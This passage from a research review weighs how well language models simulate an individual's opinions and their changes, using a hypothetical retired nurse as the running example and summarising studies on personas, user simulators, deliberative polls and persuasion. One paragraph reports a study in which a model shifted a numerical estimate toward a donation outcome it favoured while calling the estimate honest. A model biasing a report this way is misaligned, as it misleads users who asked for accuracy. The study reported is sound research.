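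Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, measured something easier by giving 15 models a standard questionnaire about morality under many assigned characters. Switching characters changed the answers by a fairly similar amount across models, with the most responsive model changing only 1.6 times as much as the least. But how consistently a model answered as the same character varied more than tenfold, and depended almost entirely on the model's family. A simulated Ana's moral opinions could therefore be steady or erratic because of the company that made the model, regardless of what is in her record.

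Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) show in *Value Leakage* that a model's values can affect its estimates, even though the model is then speaking as itself and is asked only to report what it expects. In one test, they asked models to estimate as accurately as possible how many spots there are on all living giraffes. The prompt added that the user would donate to a good or a bad cause depending on whether the estimate was above or below a threshold. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side led to the good donation.

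In one example, an estimate under 40 million would help the good cause. In the summary of its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and reached 36 million after several revisions, repeatedly describing the answer as honest. The same model made the most accurate estimates for Grief-Albert and colleagues, so good average accuracy doesn't guarantee that an estimate is free of the model's leanings. Betley and colleagues note that the biases they found are often small. Some of their tests are also artificial, but a question about insect welfare resembles them if the prompt mentions that Ana's answer will influence a real budget. A researcher could leave out the budget, or run the prompt twice with the consequences reversed and check whether the estimate changes.

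### Models trained to imitate users

Other researchers have changed the training so that the model learns to write the user's side of a conversation. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained small base models to predict the user's next message in about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. They compared these models with ordinary assistants told to act as users.

In one test, the simulated user asks a quiz question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks for the answer. A person who wanted to know the answer would be unlikely to supply it. GPT-4o, playing the user, stayed in its role only 39% of the time, compared with 94% for the larger of the two models trained on users. GPT-4o-mini, which is smaller and weaker, stayed in its role 80% of the time, so the better assistant was worse at playing the user. Training a user model from a base model also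 worked better than training one from a post-trained model. This fits both explanations, since a base model has no Assistant to remove and hasn't lost any variety.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reached a similar result by training assistants in conversations with simulated users and then testing them with real people. Giving a role-playing model a persona made it more useful for this training, but a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages was more useful still.

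A model can learn to sound like a user much more easily than it can learn what a particular user will think. In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on comments, reviews and messages from about 26,000 people, and rewarded it for matching each writer's beliefs, values and stance as well as the text. They tested it mostly on posts and articles newer than those in the training data. An automated judge gave its responses an average of 13.2 out of 100 for agreement with what people wrote, compared with 9.5 for the same model before training. When 111 participants compared simulated responses with their own, 56% rated this model's as mostly similar or nearly identical, compared with 45% for the best alternative.

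*MIMESIS* (2026) adds people's own explanations of why they sent each message. These might help a model learn how people weigh considerations, which Ana's interview doesn't show. But people's reasons for messaging a chatbot are very different from their reasons for changing their minds after a year of reading.

### Choosing how to ask about Ana

A researcher with Ana's record can use emulation, telling a post-trained model "You are Ana" and asking for her answer, or estimation, asking the model how likely Ana is, given the record, to answer in each part of the scale. With current assistants, estimation is probably the better way to get a number. It also shows the model's uncertainty. If the estimate spreads Ana's probable answers from 20 to 85, readers are unlikely to mistake the middle of that range for an answer she gave.

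However, part of the advantage of estimation may not carry over from groups to individuals. Pew's survey dates from 2019, and the models learned from later text that may have included its results or similar ones, but no text gives the distribution of Ana's possible answers. Park and colleagues showed that a post-trained model can make useful forecasts of individuals' answers when it has a full interview and survey, but they did not compare it with its base version.

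Some purposes still require emulation, such as letting Ana question her simulated self or read an argument in something like her own words. The form of the prompt then matters. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of assigning a demographic identity to five post-trained models. The models generally produced fewer stereotypes and matched real opinions more closely when the prompt presented the identity through an interviewer's questions and a participant's answers, or implied it with a name, than when it stated the identity directly. Ana's transcript is already in interview form, which is a reason to leave it as it is rather than condense it into "a retired nurse who cares about patients".

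Whether a base model would do better depends on its size and on what post-training does to the strongest models. The largest pair that Grief-Albert and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The base versions of the strongest models haven't been released, so outside researchers can't test whether the base version of a model like Claude Opus would speak for Ana more accurately than the released version estimates what she would say.

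## Counterfactual distance and the loss of fidelity

Counterfactual distance is how far the imagined question, knowledge or circumstances lie from anything in the record. For example, if the record included Ana's present opinion of insect welfare, the model would still have to imagine her year of reading. Some results are consistent with fidelity falling as the distance grows, which seems natural to expect, but a few point the other way. Most of the relevant studies also change something else along with the distance.

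### The dimensions of distance

A question can lie far from a record in at least six ways.

| Dimension | What is missing from the record | Ana's insect question |
|---|---|---|
| New question on a familiar topic | This question, though not its topic | Partly familiar, since she talked about spending on hospital wards |
| New topic | Anything on the subject | Far, since nobody asked her about insects |
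| New kind of choice | Any similar task, such as dividing real money | Near, since surveys often ask people to rate policies |
| Later time | The person's life since the record ended | One year |
| New knowledge | Facts and arguments the person has yet to meet | Far, after a year of reading |
| Changed values or character | What the person will come to care about | Unknown, since she may or may not grow fond of beetles |

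These dimensions don't add up to a single number. It is hard to say whether a question about nurses' pay in ten years is further from Ana's record than a question about insects today. The answer would also differ between people, because insects are a familiar topic to a beekeeper and a year changes some lives much more than others. The dimensions also interact. A year of reading about insects could transform Ana's view of insect welfare without changing her view of nurses' pay.

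Models also overstate the effects of some changes and understate the effects of others. Park and colleagues' simulations overreacted to short texts in experiments, typically by a factor of about five. When asked how a country's values differ from one year to another, models usually change their answers too little. Both errors would count as lost fidelity on a single scale, but correcting them requires opposite adjustments.

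The shrinkage formula sets the weight on the record using $e$, the typical error of what the record indicates about a question. If researchers instead defined distance by its effect, as this error, fidelity would fall with distance by definition, and nobody could know how far away a question was until they had tested the simulation on it.

### New questions and new topics

Ahn and colleagues found a sharp contrast between questions that the same people answered. Twin-2K-500 participants rated their support for ten policies and estimated how much of the public supported each one. They also answered 29 other questions, 21 of them from experiments in which each person saw only one version. The table gives percentages of the variance in people's departures from the average answer.

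| Questions | Stable person-by-item signal | Recovered by GPT-4.1-mini | Recovered by the person's earlier answer | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for ten policies | 55.7 | 13.4 | 38.8 | 25.3 |
| Estimated public support for them | 33.9 | 1.5 | 15.8 | 47.2 |
| 29 other questions | 49.7 | 0.4 | 25.6 | 47.7 |

The model recovered roughly 24% of the available signal on people's own policy views, 4% on their estimates of public support, and under 1% on everything else.

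People's greater consistency on the policy questions can't explain much of the contrast. A person's own earlier answer predicted their policy views better than it predicted their answers to the 29 other questions, by a factor of about 1.5. For the model's predictions, the factor was more than 30.

Political identity is a likelier explanation. A person's party is in the record and says a good deal about which policies they support, just as GPT-3 could predict Americans' ideology but not their patriotism. So the ten policies may be close to the record because one fact in it bears on all of them. The estimates of public support concern the same ten policies, yet the model recovered very little there, so a familiar topic isn't enough. (People gave the estimates on a 0–100 slider and their own views on a five-point scale, which may account for part of the drop.)

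Ana's question is about her own support for a policy, the kind of question models handled best. But insect welfare probably divides the parties much less than taxes or immigration do, so knowing how she votes would help less than usual.

One study seems to show that a model can move to new topics without losing fidelity. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 3 14B about 175 of a person's answers to a European survey of people over 50 and had it predict one answer they had removed. Five of the target questions were about retirement, the study's main interest, such as how likely people thought they were to be working full-time after 63. Ten others covered health, memory, job satisfaction and similar matters. Compared with simulations built from seven demographic facts, the fuller records brought the overall distribution of answers 27.6% closer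 to the real one on the retirement questions and 26.7% closer on the others.

However, although the ten questions were far from the topic of the study, they were close to other questions in the records. A simulation predicting how someone rated their health, for example, still had that person's other answers about health. Garzón and colleagues left such answers in because choosing which to remove would have been subjective, and they acknowledge that this may have improved the results. Simulations can also match the distribution of answers without predicting each person's answer correctly. Where they report correlations across people, the fuller record raised them for both kinds of question, from 0.08 to 0.28 for work after 63 and from 0.31 to 0.49 for satisfaction with life.

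A harder test is to build the record from a different part of life. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write descriptions of people from their film reviews, shopping histories or answers to unrelated surveys. They used these to simulate how demographic groups would answer five target surveys. The descriptions rarely did better than a single demographic fact, such as a person's sex. On the General Social Survey, the simulations misplaced about 15% of answers with one fact, and between 16% and 19% with descriptions built from other data.

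Part of this loss occurred because the model also had to guess each person's demographics and often put people in the wrong group, an error unrelated to the distance between film reviews and politics. Results improved substantially when the researchers assigned people to groups correctly. Descriptions based on other answers to the same survey worked better, and improved further as they drew on more questions.

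For a new kind of choice, the clearest evidence remains the economic games, in which Park and colleagues' richer records gave no overall improvement.

### Surveys and experiments outside the training data

A question can also be far from a model's training data, which is different from being far from a person's record. The two are easy to confuse, because a model that has learned a survey's results can seem to understand the people who took it.

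SOCRATES, the fine-tuned model tested on SocSci210, shows how large this effect can be. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) introduced both the model and the dataset, which contains 2.9 million answers from more than 400,000 people. The paper reports that SOCRATES matched the distribution of people's answers 13% better than GPT-4o, and describes its generalisation as strong. But Ahn and colleagues found the tenfold drop described earlier when they used the version trained directly on people's answers to predict individuals' answers in new experiments.

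GPT-4o-mini, which had no such training, did slightly better on the new experiments than on the old ones, so the new ones were not simply harder. Even the fine-tuned model's average answers had a correlation with the human item means of 0.91 in the old experiments, whose material it knew, but 0.50 in the new. A second version, trained to prefer one answer over another, had a smaller drop in performance but did only as well as GPT-4o-mini on the new experiments.

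Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on human behaviour in psychology experiments. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), it appears to predict some participants' decisions well in the test portion of its own dataset. Ahn and colleagues scored its predictions in the studies by Peng and colleagues, where it received a summary of each person's psychological traits. It explained 0.20% of people's departures from the average, compared with 0.18% for the original Llama model and 2.5% or more for GPT-4.1 with the same kind of summary. Training on thousands of people's choices evidently didn't teach Centaur to tell these people apart, although it started from a model that could barely do so.

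*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) reports a similar limit for groups. Imam fine-tuned an open model on more than 12 million published results to predict how the answers of groups, such as an age band in one country, differ from the national answer. On new questions, nearly all from survey families in its training data, the model's error was 12% lower than a statistical model's. But in a test of how to handle unfamiliar surveys, an earlier version's adjustments raised the share of misplaced answers on a transit operator's survey from 5.1% to 6.2%. Imam's remedy was to ignore the model where its adjustments don't help, using a rule calibrated on half of a survey's questions. Imam founded the company that sells a platform based on the model, which is a reason for some caution about the favourable results but little reason to doubt the reported failure.

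It is much harder to tell what commercial models have seen, because their developers don't publish the training data. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) tested whether models were estimating survey results or remembering them. When the prompt named a survey and question and allowed "unknown" as a reply, the models declined to give the published figure all 180 times. But when asked where their estimates came from, they named the correct survey or organisation in 30 of 90 replies, and forcing them to recall a figure made them slightly more accurate. The paper concludes that the models may still remember the results approximately. It also warns against treating a model's training cutoff as an experimental control, because a survey from after the cutoff may repeat earlier questions, and the old results often predict the new ones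 well.

Contamination is a smaller problem for individual fidelity than for ordinary accuracy, because published results contain averages and differences between groups but not individual people's answers. Once researchers subtract the item mean, a model gains nothing from having memorised that 60% of people favour a policy. It still gains from having memorised that one party favours the policy more than the other, which is another reason political questions may look easier than they are.

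### Later dates

The best test of prediction over time comes from a survey that began after the model's training data ended. In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*, Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked 1,034 American adults the same five questions about their finances and the economy three times between September and November 2026. Their simulation started from each person's first answers and circumstances, then used economic figures and news from before each later survey to predict how that person's answers would change.

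Depending on the question, 68% to 85% of people gave exactly the same answer four weeks later, so there was little change to predict. After adjusting for people's first answers, the correlation between predicted and actual change over the eight weeks was 0.089. This was higher than in 999 of 1,000 trials in which the researchers swapped predictions between people with similar first answers. The correlation is therefore probably real, but it accounts for less than 1% of the variation in how people changed.

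The later interval was, if anything, easier to predict. The correlation was 0.005 over the first four weeks, which were quiet, and 0.059 over the next four, which included the midterm elections and a fall in share prices. With about a thousand people, chance could easily produce a difference this small, but the pattern makes sense. In a quiet month, people's answers shift for private reasons that no record contains, whereas an election can push Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions. The simulation predicted such shifts between groups very well, with a correlation of 0.93 across 14 comparisons and 0.77 without the three that involved party.

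When a question is repeated, earlier answers are a strong predictor of new ones. Imam also tested the fine-tuned group model on results collected after its base model came out, most of which repeated earlier questions. Carrying forward each group's last known gap from the national figure was more accurate than using the model.

Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used a Dutch panel that questions the same people over many years. They built twins of 500 people for each of two tasks, using answers from before 2023 to predict answers from 2023 and 2024. In one task, GPT-5.4 matched people's answers 47.8% of the time with no personal information, 50.7% with background facts and 53.1% with a profile and the most relevant earlier answers. Even with years of surveys to draw on, the gain was only 5.3 percentage points. But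 the twins had to predict the panel's regular questions from one-off surveys, or the reverse, so the date and the type of question changed together, and the study can't show which reduced accuracy more.

Jia and colleagues also found that the best predictor of a correct answer was how little people's answers to the question varied. This could mislead anyone comparing near and far questions. If people agree more about the near ones, a simulation will match them more often even if it has no more information about any individual.

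The evidence on change over decades is about countries rather than individuals. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) compared four recent models with surveys of 40 countries' values from about 1999 to 2023. When the models were asked about a country without a date, their answers best matched a survey 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one, on average. Naming the year of the latest survey did not bring the answers closer to its results. In the ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically estimated only 45% to 68% of the real change, depending on the model. In the four countries that had hardly changed, they estimated more change than the surveys showed. *ChronoCulture* (2026) similarly reports that six models' predictions for different years tended to be too close together.

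Results for whole countries are a poor guide to one retired nurse, but the contrast with Park and colleagues' experiments suggests that the model may predict almost no change in Ana's views if told only that a year has passed, and far too much if given a list of the arguments she read.

### Whether fidelity has to fall

Suppose Ana's neighbour Tom says throughout his interview that taxes should pay only for police, courts and defence. His answer to the insect question is close to certain, even though nobody mentions insects. He also talks at length about his street and his weekly routine, but none of it shows whether he would rather have his bins emptied on Tuesday or Thursday, so his answer to that question is much harder to predict, even though it is closer to what he discussed.

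A simple model shows when this happens. Let a person's stable departure from the item mean be

$$d = \lambda g + u$$

where $g$ is their position on some general principle, $\lambda$ is how strongly the question depends on that principle, and $u$ is everything specific to the question. If the record reveals $g$ but nothing about $u$, and the two are unrelated, the best possible prediction recovers this share of the signal:

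$$\frac{\lambda^2\,\text{Var}(g)}{\lambda^2\,\text{Var}(g) + \text{Var}(u)}$$

Let $g$ and $u$ both have a standard deviation of 10. A remote question with $\lambda = 2$ gives 400/500, or 80%, while a near one with $\lambda = 0.5$ gives 25/125, or 20%. Distance isn't in the formula, so it matters only if remote questions depend less on principles that can be learned from the record, or more on particulars that can't. This is probably common, but not always true.

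The policy questions in Twin-2K-500 fit this account, since a person's general political outlook affects many of their answers. But a principle helps only if the model judges its strength correctly. Suchecki and Florès found that models gave people's stated values far too much weight, so a model could easily treat a principle as decisive when the person would make an exception. Ana is also a harder case than Tom, because her stroke patients and her experience of triage suggest opposite answers.

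For a later time there is a more exact argument that fidelity can't rise. Call the record $R$, Ana's present view $V_0$ and her view a year from now $V_1$. If the record bears on her later view only through her present one, information theory guarantees that

$$I(R; V_1) \le I(R; V_0)$$

where $I$ measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An opinion that merely drifts with random events meets this condition, and the record becomes a worse guide to it every month.

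A person's reflective view may not be harder to predict than their present one. Ana's answer today could be offhand and unrelated to anything she cares about. After a year of reading, her answer might follow from what she thinks about patients who can't speak, which is in her record. Then the record would be better evidence of her reflective view than of her present one, even though the reflective view is further from her actual situation.

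### An experiment with graded distances

None of these studies follows the same people across graded distances, and none tests predictions about people whose values have changed. Researchers could do both by first interviewing about a thousand people and adding nothing to the records afterward. They would then write unpublished questions, and judges who hadn't seen any answers would rate each question's distance from the records separately on each dimension. Each person would answer political and nonpolitical questions at several distances, then answer them again a few weeks later to give a retest ceiling at each distance.

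Some months later everyone would answer again, but only a randomly chosen half would have spent those months reading about one of the subjects. Comparing the two halves would separate the effect of new knowledge from the effect of time. The researchers would subtract each half's item means and compare simulations based on the full record with simulations based on demographics alone. They couldn't assign anyone new values, so to study changes in values they would have to follow people until some became parents, say, or lost their faith.

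A cheaper experiment could use existing interviews. Researchers would delete everything on the question's topic from each transcript, then everything on neighbouring topics, and compare the results with those from deleting random passages of the same length. If fidelity fell further than it did after the random deletions, the difference couldn't come from less reliable answers, political content or a survey the model had already seen, because the people and the question would stay the same. The experiment would measure only distance in topic, since deleting passages can't simulate the effect of a year of reading.

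## Predicting how people change their minds

A reflective view is a revised view, so a model that predicts one has to predict a change. If $V_0$ is Ana's present opinion and $V_1$ is her opinion after a year of reading, then

$$V_1 = V_0 + D$$

where $D$ is the revision. Most of the tests described so far measured how well models predict $V_0$, and a model can do that well without being any good at predicting $D$. Even a high score on $V_1$ proves little, because people often keep their opinions. Suppose ten people rate a policy at 40 today. A year later nine of them give the same rating and the tenth gives 80. A model that always predicts no change is right about nine people and misses the only revision.

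Revisions are also harder to measure than opinions. On a 0–100 scale, the noise in a single Twin-2K-500 answer had a standard deviation of about 16 points. A measured revision is the difference between two answers, each with its own noise, so it varies by about $16\sqrt{2}$, or 23 points, even among people who haven't changed their minds. If people's real revisions had a standard deviation of 15 points, a perfect prediction of them would correlate with the measured ones at only about 0.55. This limit partly explains the weak results for individual people.

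### A citizens' panel on two nuclear reactors

In 2017 South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume or halt construction of two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. A deliberative poll surveys a group of citizens before and after they study and discuss a question. The 471 panel members answered a first survey, received presentations and study materials, and then met for three days.

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) repeated the process with six models. The poll's organisers had published individual answers only from the large first survey, from which they recruited the panel. The researchers therefore built 498 simulated citizens, or agents, from respondents to that survey, whom they chose to match the panel's mix of sex, age and initial opinion. Each agent's prompt gave the respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party,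 but not their opinion on the reactors. The agents answered the question, read a short summary of each side's case and answered again. They then held a three-round discussion in groups of six. In a control condition, each agent wrote its three contributions without seeing anyone else's.

The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side.

| | At the start | After information | After discussion | After writing alone |
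|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real panel** | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

The real panel favoured resuming throughout, but all six simulations ended with a majority for halting. Predicting no change from the panel's first result would have missed the final result by 2.2 points, while the closest simulation missed it by 10.1.

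Some of this error comes from bad starting points, since the agents' initial support for resuming ranged from 29% to 89%. But Claude-Haiku-5.5's agents started close enough to the panel that the difference could be due to chance. After they read two summaries of almost equal length, their support fell by 17 points, while the panel's rose by about 2 at the same stage. Qwen-3.8-flash's agents were only 2 points from the panel after reading the summaries, but they did not predict its change correctly, because their own support had fallen by 28 points.

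Many of the panel's members changed their answers even though its percentages stayed steady. The share who were undecided fell from 35.8% to 3.3%. Combined with the figures in the table, this means that support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57% of the whole panel, and support for halting from about 28% to 39%. Other members may have switched sides and cancelled each other out. When the researchers gave the agents an undecided option, indecision also fell in all six models, but the newly decided agents didn't divide between the two sides as the panel's members did.

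The discussion itself contributed little. Agents in the control condition, who wrote alone and saw nobody else's words, ended within 9 points of those who took part in a discussion. After reading the summaries, 12% to 35% of the control agents changed their answer, compared with 14% to 35% of those in discussions.

All six models could correctly state that the real panel had recommended resuming, so the researchers repeated the simulation with a fictional plant name, some changed place names and no date. Three models ended 7 to 26 points further from the panel, and the other three came at most 2 points closer. Recognising the poll therefore doesn't explain the errors, and it may have made some models look better than they would on an unfamiliar question. In GPT-6-luna, these changes alone lowered the agents' initial support for resuming from 69.5% to 43.2%.

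In another test, the researchers showed each agent an argument against its position and varied only the source label. In GPT-6-sol, 18% of agents switched sides when the label attributed the argument to another participant, 34% when it named an expert, 75% when there was no label, and 93% when it attributed the argument to the agent's own previous contribution. In every model, at least 81% switched when the argument was labeled as their own. A simulated Ana who writes down her thoughts and rereads them may therefore be unusually easily persuaded by her own text, which matters for how far her views drift over many steps of reflection.

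The study has clear limits as a test of how well models simulate individuals. Five facts are far less than Ana's record contains, and three short rounds are a poor substitute for three days with experts, moderators and question-and-answer sessions. The models also ran with their reasoning turned off. Because the organisers didn't release individual answers from the later surveys, Jang and colleagues could compare only the totals, not which people changed their minds.

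### How far a simulated person moves

The same paper includes debates on Korean policy questions, such as whether to enforce environmental rules through penalties or voluntary effort. These agents played invented citizens, each with a short life story. Most groups started with three agents on each side. Across the six models, 41% to 50% of agents had changed sides after three rounds of debate, compared with 39% to 44% when writing alone. In five of the models, the average split was almost the same in both conditions. Other agents' arguments affected individual groups somewhat, mainly on the question about environmental rules.

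The researchers also set up groups in which everyone started on the same side. With GPT-6-sol, on six of the seven questions they could test this way, groups that started on opposite sides ended up close together. In the most striking case, groups of six GPT-6-luna agents who all wanted to improve the school curriculum ended with all six preferring more support for childcare. In the real survey, 58% preferred childcare support.

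In GPT-6-sol, the groups usually ended on the side that most of the simulated citizens had chosen when asked individually. This suggests that discussion mostly moved the agents towards the simulator prior and erased their initial differences. Smith left open whether people's idealised desires would converge. A simulation like this one would seem to show that they converge through reflection, even if the simulated people had only the model in common.

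Adding one line to the first-round prompt, reminding agents which side they had chosen, cut the share who later changed sides from 40–49% to 0–15%, depending on the model. The reminder seems to have worked by affecting what the agents then wrote, because when the researchers hid an agent's own contributions before asking for its final view, 14–65% of agents changed sides.

In the nuclear simulation, the reminder gave the real respondent's first answer, which often contradicted what the agent had just said. Between 88% and 100% of the agents it contradicted ended on the side named in the reminder. The final percentages moved closer to the panel's, but mostly because the agents took the side the prompt gave them.

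How far a simulated Ana revises her opinion could therefore depend on whether the prompt mentions her current one. The model may ignore her starting point if the prompt leaves it out, and may predict no change if the prompt includes it. A researcher could test this by running both versions. If Ana ends at 75 in one and 30 in the other, the wording has determined most of the revision, and neither number is a good forecast.

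Reading the transcripts wouldn't reveal the problem. Two other models graded the GPT-6-sol discussions for how well agents justified their positions, respected other views and responded to each other. Groups in which nobody changed sides scored at least as high as groups in which many did. Over a discussion, the agents also nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave, so models may be useful for supplying arguments even when they can't predict which ones will persuade people.

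### Which arguments persuade people

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to challenge it. When a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a delta. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) collected 3,016 pairs of replies from the forum. The two replies in each pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. The researchers gave eight models one reply at a time, told each model that it had written the post, and asked whether the reply had changed its view.

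They compared the models' answers with the posters' decisions using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Since half of the replies had earned a delta, chance agreement was 50% no matter how often a model answered yes. The models' kappas ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, so they were right 54% to 59% of the time.

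The models agreed more with each other than with the posters. Kappas between pairs of models ranged from 0.190 to 0.548, and even the lowest was slightly higher than any model's kappa with the posters. Noise in the human decisions probably accounts for some of this difference. A poster may have skipped a good reply, or may have changed their mind only after a longer exchange, which the dataset still counts as a failure. Even so, a researcher who asks three models about Ana and gets three similar answers shouldn't treat them as independent evidence.

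Chen and colleagues then looked for features of replies that made persuasion more likely. Longer replies and replies with links did better with both people and models. Replies with more new content, measured by how few words they shared with the original post, were more likely to persuade people (odds ratio 1.15) but less likely to persuade models (0.91). An odds ratio above 1 means that a feature is associated with higher odds of success. Confident wording also did better with people but made no clear difference to models.

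Purely emotional replies persuaded people 42% of the time and models 24% of the time. These replies made up only about 1% of the sample, so this difference is less certain than the one for new content.

If the pattern for new content holds for longer reading, a model might predict that Ana would respond most to books about subjects she already discusses, such as patients and hospital budgets. She might actually be more affected by a subject she had never considered, such as how bees learn.

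All eight models predicted fewer changes of mind when the researchers asked them to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer instead of speaking as the poster. Gemini-2.5-Flash went from saying that about 80% of replies had succeeded to saying that about 20% had, but it got no better at telling which replies worked. It was wrong 46% of the time when speaking as the poster and 47% of the time as an observer.

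The models saw what each poster believed and why, but had no other information about them. So the study tests whether models can recognise a persuasive reply, and it can't show how much a long record of each person would help. People who post on ChangeMyView have also asked for counterarguments, which probably makes them easier to persuade than most people.

### Following the same people before and after

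*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) uses data on how individual people revised their beliefs. In an earlier experiment, people had rated how much they believed statements about immigration or about oil and fuel, seen other participants' ratings and reasons, and then had a chance to change their own ratings. The researchers used 12 open models to create simulated twins of 341 of these people and put the twins through the same steps.

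People changed their ratings less than the models did, and a person's change correlated weakly with their twin's. The models also conformed more to others' ratings. In people, the correlation between how far others' ratings were above or below their own and how much they then changed was about 0.32. It was higher in 11 of the 12 models, reaching 0.55.

This test was harder than it needed to be, because each twin started from its own first rating instead of the person's. Among the models, the highest correlation between twins' and people's first ratings was only 0.31. If a person started at 1 and their twin at 4, the same group of moderate opinions would pull them in opposite directions, even if the model perfectly captured how that person responds to others. The records also contained only demographics and a short personality test, and Proma and colleagues suggest that richer records might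 improve the predictions.

Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE*, told each twin the person's real initial opinion and their reasons for it. Their dataset covers 2,788 Americans who discussed one of 107 disputed topics in groups of four and gave their opinions privately before and after. It includes individual before-and-after answers, which the Korean poll's organisers didn't release. Even with the right starting opinions, groups of twins moved towards agreement more strongly than the real groups did.

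Fine-tuning three small models on what people had written brought the amount of agreement closer to the human level, even on topics that weren't in the training data, though differences in how opinions changed remained. The improvement suggests that a model can learn from examples roughly how stubborn people are, but it would need examples of Ana to learn how stubborn she is.

Berjawi, Khatoun and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics*. They built digital twins of real Twitter users, with estimates of each user's style, emotions and stubbornness, and placed them in a copy of the users' network. On a scale from −1 to 1, the twins' predictions were off by an average of 0.150 in discussions of COVID-19 and 0.121 in discussions of the 2020 American election. These errors were less than half those of the best traditional model, which calculates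 each person's new opinion from a formula without using what anyone wrote.

However, "opinion" in this study means how positive or negative a user's tweets sound, so someone who angrily defends vaccines could get a low score without doubting them. Predicting a user's score at each moment with little error also isn't the same as predicting changes, since a prediction of no change would be accurate too for users whose tone hardly varies.

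### Simulators with an explicit set of beliefs

Another approach stores the simulated person's beliefs outside the language model and changes them by a fixed rule. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) built such a simulator around Bayesian networks, which are sets of linked beliefs, each with a probability, in which a change to one belief affects the others. For example, the belief that social media are making people stupid might be linked to the belief that short videos reduce attention span.

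The simulator handles each persuasive message in three steps. A language model first splits the message into claims and judges which beliefs each claim bears on, how strongly and in which direction. A formula then raises or lowers the probabilities of those beliefs, and the changes spread to the main claim. Finally, a language model writes a reply that fits the new probabilities.

This design avoided some failures of ordinary role-play. The researchers compared real arguments from GPT-5 with a "naive" persuader that only repeated that the claim was true or false. An ordinary model playing the person moved about 8 points more (out of 100) in response to the repetition than to the arguments. In one case, repetition moved its agreement with a claim about internet censorship from 3% to 92%, while GPT-5's arguments left it at 3%. The network simulator moved about 7 points more in response to the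 arguments than to the repetition.

Another language model rated how human the simulated conversations and belief changes seemed. The network simulator scored 81.3 out of 100, real people scored 80.0 and the ordinary model scored 64.7. The first two scores are too close to separate. The ratings also measure only whether a change of mind looks typical, so a simulated Ana could score well and still reach an opinion that the real Ana would not.

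One test did compare the simulators with specific people. Moore and colleagues asked 76 participants about a single claim and several related beliefs, before and after a conversation. They started each simulator from beliefs similar to a participant's and compared its final beliefs with the participant's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the network simulator and 0.145 for the ordinary model. Using the answers of another participant with similar starting beliefs gave an error of 0.151. They call this a pilot result because the differences are so small.

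Another person's answers are also a fairly easy standard to beat, because that person has quirks of their own. If the final answers of people with similar starting beliefs are roughly normally distributed, predicting their average should reduce the error by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, to about 0.107, well below any simulator's error. So the experiment provides no evidence yet that the simulators capture anything about a person beyond their starting beliefs.

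The human conversations in the same study also show why an average change in belief can mislead. The researchers divided 84 people into two groups by how their beliefs changed. The 44 people in one group moved an average of about 4 points towards the persuader's position, while the 40 in the other moved an average of about 44 points. Their method would split almost any set of people into two groups, so these may not be two natural types. But predicting that everyone would move by the overall average of about 23 points would be inaccurate for both groups.

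An explicit rule could allow for such differences. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, put several mathematical rules for changing beliefs into prompts and asked models to judge evidence from historical London criminal trials. One of the rules adds two exponents to Bayes' rule:

$$\text{new odds} = (\text{old odds})^{\alpha} \times (\text{strength of evidence})^{\beta}$$

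With both exponents equal to 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. A $\beta$ below 1 describes someone who responds too little to evidence. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 20% chance that beetles feel pain, or odds of 0.25, and she reads about an experiment whose result is six times as likely if they do as if they don't. Bayes' rule raises her odds to 1.5, or 60%. If her $\beta$ is 0.5, her odds rise to only about 0.61, or 38%.

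Large models followed the stated rules reasonably well, while small ones needed extra training. So a researcher can separately specify what a simulated person believes at the start and how readily they change their mind. But Cheng and colleagues chose these values themselves, and someone would have to measure Ana's. The rule also covers only her belief about beetles. Even if she became certain that beetles feel pain, she could still want the money spent on hospitals.

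### Predicting one person's reactions to messages

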